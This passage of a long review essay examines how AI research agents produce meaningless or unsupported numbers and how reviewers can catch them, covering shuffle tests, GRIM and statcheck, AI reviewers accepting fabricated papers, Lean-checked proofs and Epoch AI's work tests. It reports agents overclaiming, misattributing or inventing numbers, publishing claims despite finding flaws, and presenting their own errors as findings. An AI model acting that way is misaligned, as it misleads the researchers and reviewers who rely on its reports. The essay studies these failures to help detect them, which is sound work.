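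The two studies tested different sets of models, which can account for much of the conflict between them. AutoResearchEval did not include any of the three agents that passed an integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. Claude Opus 4.8 was in both studies and did badly in both, failing the integrity check on all 15 papers. The six weaker agents in *Into the Unknown* passed between 54% and 67% of integrity items, a narrow range like those in AutoResearchEval. The two studies are therefore consistent with a sharp improvement in the newest models.

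*Into the Unknown* and AutoResearchEval also measured different things. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found misleading comparisons or conclusions in three of Claude Opus 4.8's 15 papers (20%). The judge in AutoResearchEval found overclaiming in 86% of the same model's runs. The tasks differed, but the gap is so large that the judges probably also had different standards for what counts as overclaiming. Neither figure is the true rate at which the model overclaims.

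The improvement is clearest for faults an agent can catch by comparing its paper with its own files. The newest agents, which knew the rules in advance, invented less work and misreported fewer numbers. None of the top three had a paper marked for misleading comparisons or conclusions, which is encouraging, but that judge rarely marked any agent for them.

A finding can be reported truthfully and still be meaningless. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the integrity items, but in the simulated employment trials it reported a significant effect in 54% of the datasets that contained no effect. Running the three best agents on AutoResearchEval's tasks, with a judge from another developer, would show whether their conclusions are now as sound as their records.

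### No matched human comparison

Fei and colleagues often contrast agents with a human researcher, who "has to fix" a broken baseline before a paper goes out, but they didn't measure how often human researchers do so. None of these studies had people do the same tasks under the same conditions and then graded their work the same way. The 78.1% therefore can't show that agents overclaim more than scientists do, or by how much.

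A fair comparison would give human researchers the same questions, tools and budget as the agents, and have a judge grade the papers without knowing who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues had two human papers on the same questions, but those took months and far more computing, and their authors also graded the agents. An easier first step would be to run AutoResearchEval's judge, with the same quota, on the published papers behind its tasks wherever the code and data are public. People rarely keep complete logs, so the judge would miss many of their discarded analyses and undercount their faults. But if it still found overclaiming in most of the human papers, the high rate for agents would be weak evidence of a problem specific to AI.

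## How can a reviewer tell that a number is empty?

The AI judges in those audits could open every file and log, but most reviewers can't. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or run logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A reviewer should therefore start with checks that need only the report, then move on to those that need the code, the data and a budget for reruns.

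| Check, in order | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| What value would have counted against the claim? | Claims that any result would support | A threshold so low that noise passes it |
| Does the building rule fix the number? | Construction artifacts | Rules that only push the number in one direction |
| Does shuffled or random input give much the same number? | Effects of chance, searching and the pipeline | Confounding, and measures that don't fit their names |
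| Does another model or prompt give much the same number? | Results that depend on one setup | Faults that all the setups share |
| Would the conclusion change without the number? | Decoration | An empty number that the conclusion rests on |

### Questions that need no computing

The reviewer should decide what value would count against the claim before looking at the reported one, because it is easy to set a threshold just below a number one has already seen. For the soil carbon map, the threshold is the modularity below which the author would have concluded that the field has no separate schools. If the report doesn't give one, the reviewer can describe the method, without the result, to a fresh session of the agent and ask it for a threshold.

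Some claims fail at this point. Buehler, for example, counted both steady and sudden growth in a concept's links in the system's favor. But a threshold isn't enough, because the agent may answer "0.3", which a search for the best partition easily exceeds in many random graphs.

To check whether the building rule alone produces the number, the reviewer keeps the rule, replaces the content with something meaningless, and works out the number by hand. Roget's headings, for example, would score about 0.97 with any words under them. Filters are another common cause of empty numbers. Suppose an agent extracts 1,000 relations, discards those with a confidence score below 0.9, and reports that the average confidence in its knowledge graph is 0.94. The filter guarantees an average of at least 0.9, however bad the relations are.

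When a rule favors high values without guaranteeing them, as when an agent reports the best of many analyses, the rule's effect is difficult to work out by hand. Running the pipeline on data that can't support the claim is an easier way to measure it.

### The shuffle test

1. Choose the statistic and decide which values count as more extreme.
2. Choose what to shuffle, so that shuffling breaks the claimed relation and leaves everything else as it was. If the claim is that a treatment works, shuffle the labels that record who received it.
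3. Run the whole pipeline on the shuffled data, including any search for the best result, and record the statistic.
4. Repeat this many times, usually 99 or 999.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as extreme as the real result}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

Suppose an agent compares two groups on 20 unrelated outcomes and reports only the largest gap, which is 2.5 standard errors. A reviewer shuffles the group labels 999 times and recalculates the gap for that one outcome. It is at least as large as the reported gap in 12 shuffles, so *p* = 13/1,000, or 0.013. The reviewer then repeats the test but picks the largest of the 20 gaps in each shuffle, as the agent did with the real data. Now 220 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the reported one, so *p* = 221/1,000, or 0.221. The finding is weak because this procedure would produce a gap that large from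 noise more than one time in five.

The 1 in the formula's numerator and denominator counts the real data, which are one more possible arrangement if the claim is false. Leaving it out allows *p* to be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of 30,000 genes with no real effects and 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 genes would get a *p* of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can raise a *p* of zero. The formula also sets a minimum *p*, which is 0.05 for 19 shuffles and 0.001 for 999.

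Choosing what to shuffle takes the most thought. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* states the general rule, which is to shuffle "in a manner consistent with the null hypothesis". If researchers treat some patients and measure every patient ten times, the reviewer must shuffle the treatment labels between patients. Shuffling them between individual measurements would ignore that measurements from the same patient resemble each other, and could make a chance difference look significant.

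The test also covers only the steps that the reviewer reruns. *Analytical choices drive toxicogenomic potency estimates* studied software that looks for genes whose activity changes with the dose of a chemical. The paper shuffled the dose labels 100 times and counted how many genes the same selection step picked each time. It did not rerun the later analysis on the shuffled data, so the test could not reveal a fault there.

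When an agent chose the analysis after seeing the data, the reviewer has to rerun the agent on the shuffled data, not just its final code. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated employment trials, the analyses that GPT-6-Luna picked were individually valid tests, so rerunning only the final code on shuffled data would have confirmed most of its false findings. Rerunning the agent costs more, but at the roughly $3 per analysis that Gao and Xiao paid, 99 shuffled runs would cost about $300. Similarly, if a language model built a graph from papers, the reviewer should scramble the text before the model reads it instead of only rewiring the finished graph.

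A number can pass the shuffle test and still mislead. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability, and the link would be clearly stronger than in shuffled data. It exists because older children have bigger feet and read better. Shuffling removes any link between two variables, whatever its cause, so passing the test shows only that some link exists.

### Another model, another prompt

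A reviewer who repeats the work with another model can find out whether the result depends on one setup. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured how often false results survive this change. They used two tasks in which they knew the truth:

- Models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. People presumably wrote all of them, because public chatbots did not yet exist.
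- Models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time.

The researchers tested 20 models in 11 setups with different prompts, sampling settings and batch sizes. They counted a false effect when a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. When they ran the same setup on the next model released, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries.

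For comparison, 76% of all usable diary results were below the 53% bar, so a false effect on one model made a false effect on the next hardly more likely. This suggests that most of the false effects were due to chance and that almost any new measurement would have removed them. For the reviews, however, only 12% of all usable results reached the bar, but 26% of those that followed a false effect did. Some errors evidently carry over between models. For example, three models released in a row, from two companies, each labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written when given them in batches of ten.

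A result that disappears when the analysis is rerun with another model deserves little trust, but one that persists may only reflect a fault common to both runs. For example, an artifact of how the data were constructed will always persist if the construction rule stays the same.

### Deleting the number

For the last check, the reviewer crosses out the number and rereads the argument. If other evidence still supports the conclusion, the number was unnecessary, and the reviewer can judge the report without it. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on the number, and the results of the earlier checks determine whether the reviewer can accept that conclusion.

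A reviewer can also test this on the agent by giving it the same methods and results in several fresh sessions, but with the modularity changed from 0.93 to 0.20. If the agent still concludes in most sessions that soil carbon research has separate schools, the conclusion never depended on the score. Zhang and Li ran the same kind of test when they removed and reversed the evidence. But an agent that changes its conclusion may still be following a bad rule of thumb, such as the 0.3 threshold for modularity.

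### Why consistent numbers can be empty

Statisticians already have quick tools for finding wrong numbers in papers. One of them, the GRIM test, checks whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, their total is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A reported mean of 3.47 is impossible because the total would have to be 69.4.

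Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, tried this on 260 psychology articles. They could apply the test to 71 of them, and 36 of those contained at least one mean that appeared impossible. The test weakens as samples grow. With 20 answers, a random mean with two decimals has a one-in-five chance of passing, and with 100 or more answers every such mean passes.

A failure isn't proof of misconduct either. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test requires whole-number data and a known sample size. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the remaining 19 answers could add up to 66, giving a mean of 66/19, or 3.47.

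Statcheck is a program that recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. For example, a *t* statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, so a reported value of 0.04 would wrongly make the result significant. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and one in eight had an error that may have affected a conclusion.

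GRIM and statcheck compare a number with other numbers in the same paper, so a correctly calculated number passes even if it is meaningless. Three novelty ratings of 9, 9 and 8 have a mean of 8.67, which passes GRIM even if the ratings don't measure novelty. The p-value of 0.019 that Claude Code found in Kucharski's random data would pass statcheck, because the arithmetic was presumably right. Agents that calculate with code may rarely make the errors these tools were designed to find.

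### Which run did the number come from?

If the agent's files are available, a reviewer can also check whether a number belongs to the result it describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied how well this works on papers from *Into the Unknown*. They set aside 45 of their 256 labeled numbers as settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and they found no source for the remaining six. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, numbers that belonged to something else make up the four in five unsupported numbers mentioned earlier.

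| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's result |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | The seconds that one step took |

A simple search of the files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, and it may miss invented numbers too. When the researchers slightly altered the numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered values matched something in the files. Numbers invented from nothing might match less often, since the altered values were close to real results, but agents' files contain so many numbers that a match is weak evidence that a number is supported.

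For each match, the group's own checker also counts the words that the sentence or table cell in the paper shares with the stored number's label and file path. It then tries ten nearby values as decoys and certifies the number only if the real value scores high enough and beats all ten. By the shuffle formula, when none of the ten decoys scores as well, *p* is 1/11, or 0.09. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker certified it because the file had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

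Of the checker's 85 certifications, 78 were correct, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84–97%), but it certified only about 23% of the numbers. Annotators traced 80 of the 126 numbers it left uncertified to the right source, so a reviewer who treated "unverified" as "false" would have been wrong 63% of the time. Two members of the research team supplied the labels, and the papers came from a single benchmark, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

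The group gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the annotators. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the two methods certified the same 52, 51 of them correctly. A reviewer could accept the numbers that pass both and look up the others by hand.

Verdicts on whole papers were less dependable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the benchmark's own instructions, and it passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for the official judge. Each judge was highly consistent when regrading the same paper, so rerunning one judge would not have exposed the disagreement. The two also differed in software and file access, and nobody determined which was closer to expert opinion. A pass rate from one AI judge therefore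 depends partly on how strict that judge is.

None of this catches an empty number: the soil carbon map's 0.93 would be easy to certify.

### Making agents supply the evidence

Reviewers would have less to do if agents had to produce this evidence themselves. Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from existing data come with an attempted refutation, and that reviewers use their own agents to try to refute it too. To show why this is needed, they gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One reported that people with more vitamin D have slightly fewer symptoms of depression (*p* = 0.0006), and the other found no association (*p* = 0.855).

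The two results conflict less than the conclusions do. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points for every 10 extra units of vitamin D. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The prompts also steered the agents toward different methods. The example shows how easily an agent can write either conclusion, but Fa and Culjak didn't test whether requiring an attempt at refutation would lead to better conclusions.

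*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called POPPER. One agent designs a test that the hypothesis could fail. It sees the names of the data columns but not the data, so it can't choose a test by its result. A second agent runs the test and returns a p-value, which the system converts into a score that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. POPPER multiplies the scores from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10.

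In one example, which tested whether a gene regulates an immune signal, the first p-value of 1.0 gave a score of 0.5. The second, 0.0088, gave 5.3, and multiplying the two scores gave 2.7. Later tests raised the product to 30.8. An unfavorable result lowers the product, so the system can't gain by running more tests and leaving out the failures.

Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets to measure POPPER's false positive rate, against a target of 10%. POPPER accepted 8–10% of the false hypotheses and 58–64% of the true ones. Without a step that rejects irrelevant tests, it accepted 13–34% of the false hypotheses. POPPER also needs a capable model. With the small Claude Haiku 3.5, it accepted 78% of the false hypotheses on one biology task. Because shuffling removes misleading correlations along with real effects, these rates don't show how often POPPER would mistake a correlation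 for a cause.

Another proposal is to fix the analysis plan in advance. In ordinary preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis before they collect data. This offers little protection when a language model produces or labels the data, because a researcher can try every prompt on the model first and then register the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the plan and running it on the next suitable model to be released, since nobody can have tried prompts on it yet. When they did this in March 2026, six of the seven false effects from the previous model disappeared. Real effects were about as easy to detect as in a repeat with the same model. The average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks.

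*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for studies in which AI agents stand in for human subjects, but does not test whether such plans help. Neither approach fully covers an agent that analyzes an existing survey, since the agent may already have seen the data. In that case, someone else would have to hold back part of the data until the agent had committed to a plan.

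A third approach puts the checks in software that the agent can't overrule. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes two gates. Before a run, the agent must list the files and measurements that would prove success. After the run, a program looks for them in an experiment log and blocks the claim if they are missing. Chen tested three systems once on each of eight small tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent made unsupported claims on all eight tasks without gates, on two with only the later gate, and on none with both.

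This is weak evidence, because the test was close to circular. Chen counted a claim as unsupported if the required evidence was missing from the log, and the later gate blocks those same claims. The system without gates didn't have to keep a log, so its score partly reflects missing records. Chen also writes that the later gate caught both bad claims in the middle system, yet counts them as failures.

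The gates could still help stop claims about work that never happened, but they don't test what a number means. A gate against empty numbers would also have to require results from shuffled input, and block the claim whenever the number from the real input fell among them.

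## How well do human and AI reviewers catch empty numbers?

A reviewer with no time for a shuffle test has to rely on an impression of the paper, and meaningless mathematics can improve that impression. Eriksson (2012) showed this in *The nonsense math effect* with 200 American adults, recruited online, who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on job prospects after prison, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end with a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

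The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The intervals in the table follow from the published means and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
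| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The paper lists medicine among the unaffected fields, but its sixteen participants from medicine are too few to show that medical training protects anyone. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson didn't test the effect of adding a sentence without an equation, so some participants may have given higher ratings because the added sentence mentioned additional work. In a related 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

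Someone with mathematical training could see that Eriksson's equation didn't belong. A modularity of 0.93 is harder to dismiss, because the formula is real and the score does describe the graph. A mathematician who has never worked with networks could check every step of the calculation and still not know that a plain ring of nodes scores about as high.

### AI reviewers and unsound papers

AI reviewers know the mathematics, but polished presentation can sway them too. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers about experiments that never took place, and had three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) review them. To set a realistic pass mark, the researchers had the same three models score 200 real submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference, then chose the mark that would pass a share of them closest to the conference's 32% acceptance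 rate.

At that mark, the panel accepted 32–67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented them. At a slightly lower mark, it accepted 49–82%. Acceptance was therefore no evidence that a paper described real work. In the worst case, a reader who thought a paper had a 50% chance of describing real work should have lowered that estimate to 32% on learning that the panel had accepted it.

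The reviewers often raised concerns that didn't affect their scores. At least one of the three raised an integrity concern about 31–52% of the fabricated papers. But o3, which raised the most concerns, still gave a passing score to 26–52% of the papers it flagged. AI research agents do something similar when they find a serious flaw in their own work and publish the claim anyway.

Jiang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each of 100 papers, 50 real and 50 fabricated, contained fabricated or unsupported results. The models answered this question either on its own or as part of a full review.

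| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Belief that a flagged paper is fabricated, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, full review | 82% | 45% | 1.8 | 65% |
| o3, question alone | 98% | 84% | 1.2 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1, question alone | 24% | 12% | 2.0 | 67% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 64% | 74% | 0.9 | 46% |

In a full review, the other two models flagged no fabricated papers. The ratio of 2.0 for GPT-4.1 compares about 12 papers with six, so chance could explain it. Adding the question to the review led the panel to raise more concerns but also to accept 44% of papers instead of 28%. Those percentages include both real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

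These were 2025 models that read each paper once, without its code or data, and no human reviewers did the same task. The fabricated papers had invented numbers rather than empty ones. A reader can spot an empty number from a description of the method, but usually needs the code or data to spot an invented one, so the acceptance rates don't apply to empty numbers. The gap between noticing a problem and acting on it probably does apply, since it doesn't depend on the kind of problem.

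In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reviewer that combines five reviews into one decision on real conference submissions. On papers from 2025, too recent to be in its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment, but they made the opposite mistakes.

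| | Human reviewers | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Likelihood ratio of "accept" as evidence of a good paper | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of "reject" as evidence of a bad paper | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Human reviewers rejected about half of the good papers, and the AI reviewer accepted about half of the bad ones. The AI reviewer's rejections are therefore more reliable than its approvals. "Good" here means only that the conference accepted the paper, and the figures for human reviewers come from a different conference and year.

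Yamada and colleagues also submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, and human reviewers scored one of them above the acceptance threshold. We can learn little from this about whether people can spot weak AI research, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, there was a 97% chance that at least one would pass.

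### Judging research that nobody has done yet

Reviewers who accept a paper are partly judging whether the work was worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests that judgment separately, before there are any results to check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher who felt confident scored at least two points apart, and the model being tested has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

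Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The 60% is weak evidence of judgment. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score typically differs from 50% by about five points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average.

Other results suggest that Claude Fable 5 wasn't only guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But these figures imply that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, although the scoring guide warned against this.

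The 77% agreement rate among researchers also needs careful interpretation, because it applies to pairs chosen because a confident researcher saw a clear difference. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. If researchers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement implies that a perfect judge would match the labels only about 87% of the time. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, so the test measures agreement with experts, not correctness.

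Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Models do much better when they can measure whether an idea worked. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning problems. For each one, the model designed an experiment, a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results, and the model used those results to design the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a related split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

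Empty numbers are hard to catch because the code runs, the score is high, and a rerun gives the same score. A shuffle test gives reviewers a second score, computed on shuffled data, to compare with the first. They can then check part of what they would otherwise have to judge, but someone still has to decide what to shuffle.

### Checking integrity and scoring quality

AI reviewers are most clearly useful for checks that people could do but usually don't. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals in which only 5% of individual reviewers mentioned opening the study's preregistered plan. Some may have opened it without mentioning it, but 5% is very low for a plan that is meant to be compared with the paper. The mismatched p-values that statcheck found were also in published papers, most of which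 reviewers had presumably read. An AI reviewer with access to the files can compare the paper with its code, as the judge in AutoResearchEval did.

Hullman supports this kind of work, which she calls integrity filtering. It checks that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that the code reproduces the results and the references exist. She objects to epistemic filtering, in which software ranks research by signals such as replication, robustness or preregistration. She surveyed 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation, and 23 of them linked the quality of research to signals that software can detect.

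Hullman argues that these signals can be present in bad research and absent from good research. If test data leak into a model's training, the model will outperform competing models on every rerun, so the false result will replicate. A real effect can fail to replicate because the new study is too small. A signal's usefulness can also depend on the question. In a worked example based on psychology studies, she calculated that knowing either that a result was significant or that it had replicated helped in judging how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but not in judging whether its reported direction was right.

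Authors also adapt to how their papers are scored. If journals demanded a shuffle test with every paper, an agent could comply by choosing a null model so unrealistic that almost any real data would pass. Hullman therefore wants developers of review tools to state what each signal is evidence of, which decision it should affect and when it would mislead. She doubts that leaving the decision to a person is enough, because people tend to over-rely on automated flags when they lack the time or expertise to check them.

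Baumann and colleagues (2026) call for a halt to AI-generated reviews until tests show that authors can't game them. According to Hullman, their experiments with ICLR 2026 reviews showed that authors can game AI reviews by rewriting a paper with AI, and that AI reviews were less varied than human ones. She replies that any reviewer who relies on indirect signs of quality can be gamed. Eriksson's participants showed that this is true of people too. Neither Hullman's paper nor Eriksson's experiment compares the harm from automated scoring with the harm from the overworked human reviewers it would assist.

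### Too many papers to review

Journals are interested in AI review despite these faults because human peer review is "in crisis" (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). Part of the strain comes from formulaic papers based on public data such as the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). A dataset with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs of variables, and about 250 of those pairs would pass a 5% significance test even if every variable were random noise. Each of those 250 could become a paper that reports a correctly calculated p-value for a relationship that doesn't exist.

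Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, report that an agent can produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes without a person choosing the hypothesis or interpreting the results. For some datasets, they estimate that mass-produced papers now outnumber legitimate ones ten to one, but they don't explain how they reached that figure.

If illegitimate papers outnumber legitimate ones ten to one, a random paper has a 9% chance of being legitimate. If reviewers could tell the two kinds apart as well as the human reviewers in the 2021 experiment told good conference papers from bad, a paper they accepted would have a 22% chance of being legitimate. If they did only as well as Yamada and colleagues' AI reviewer, the chance would be 14%. An increase in illegitimate submissions would therefore make accepted papers less trustworthy, even if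 reviewers became no worse at judging them.

The publisher Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year for being simple queries of public data, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES. These figures come from *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by MedPage Today. Frontiers now requires any manuscript that only analyzes public data to include a validating experiment or further data from the authors' own institution.

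This rule partly targets empty numbers, because new data can show that a claim is false. But whether it applies depends on the source of the data, so it can block a sound analysis by someone without a laboratory and doesn't stop an empty number calculated from private data.

A cap on the number of papers each person may submit would limit volume regardless of quality. Under a limit of two a month, for example, someone could still submit two empty papers, but someone with three careful ones would have to hold one until the next month.

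Barnett and Spick consider bans on papers from public datasets a second-best solution. They would prefer that researchers publicly register a protocol before receiving the data, and that universities and funders stop rewarding the number of papers. Registration would let readers see when an author had planned many analyses and published one, though Barnett and Spick warn that fraudsters could register thousands of protocols. Registration would also do little about a statistic that was empty from the start, because the soil carbon agent could register its plan to maximize modularity, follow it exactly and still report 0.93.

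## Which research can be delegated to AI agents, and on what terms?

Whether a research group should delegate a task to an agent depends largely on whether someone can check the result without trusting the agent. If an agent writes a sorting program, a person can run it on a few lists and see whether they come out in order. The result is harder to check when an agent maps soil carbon research, decides that high modularity means success and reports 0.93, because the agent also chose the standard for judging it.

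Many tasks fall between these two. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks by strength. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests that a program must pass and physical experiments. Human judgment, weak signals and a model's own evaluation rank lowest. Nine systems in their sample ran a closed research loop, but only one had outside validation within the loop, and it predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues caution that their two coders agreed less well on autonomy than on whether a system's code was public.

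### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its checker verifies that every step follows from the axioms. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof, however long it is, but still has to read the theorem and its definitions. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a Lean file mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd", the proof would take one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof even though it would show nothing about primes.

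Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, concludes that AI-written Lean code carries an important signal, but only after further tests. It warns against blind trust because Lean's checker has had a bug and AI systems exploit loopholes. When the post was written, nobody had systematically done the further tests for OpenAI's papers.

A committee of five physicists carried out such a review of OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

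In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the Lean definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem that required only some quantum field theory in four dimensions would have a cruder version of this fault, since physicists have long had one whose particles never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, which no proof checker could have detected. It had finished reviewing this submission by November 25, but it released OpenAI's remaining material marked as unassessed.

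A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. A mathematician who wants to reuse a step of the written proof can't rely on the Lean proof to verify that step, although the mismatch doesn't make the Lean theorem false.

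Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop), which no program can solve. This means that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text, but it doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper.

### Scores that people set in advance

No proof checker like Lean exists for experiments, but researchers can choose the measure of success before the agent starts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), AI agents reduced ten measurable alignment failures, or ways that models don't behave as intended, in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

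This is good evidence that agents can improve a score when the problem is already well understood. But the score may no longer measure deception afterward, because a model can also score better by learning what the test looks like. A group that delegates such work should hide some of its tests from the agents.

A fixed measure can also expose a weak result that an agent presents as a strong one. In InnovationEval, agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved at most 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Readers don't have to rely on the agents' claims, because the researchers chose the comparison.

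### When the agent has to judge what is good

The research organization Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning projects and drafting short articles. Its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. Much of this work can't be checked automatically, so the agent has to judge when a draft is good enough and which findings matter.

The first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

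In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when they were an artifact of the limit.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem for an agent that reviews its own work.

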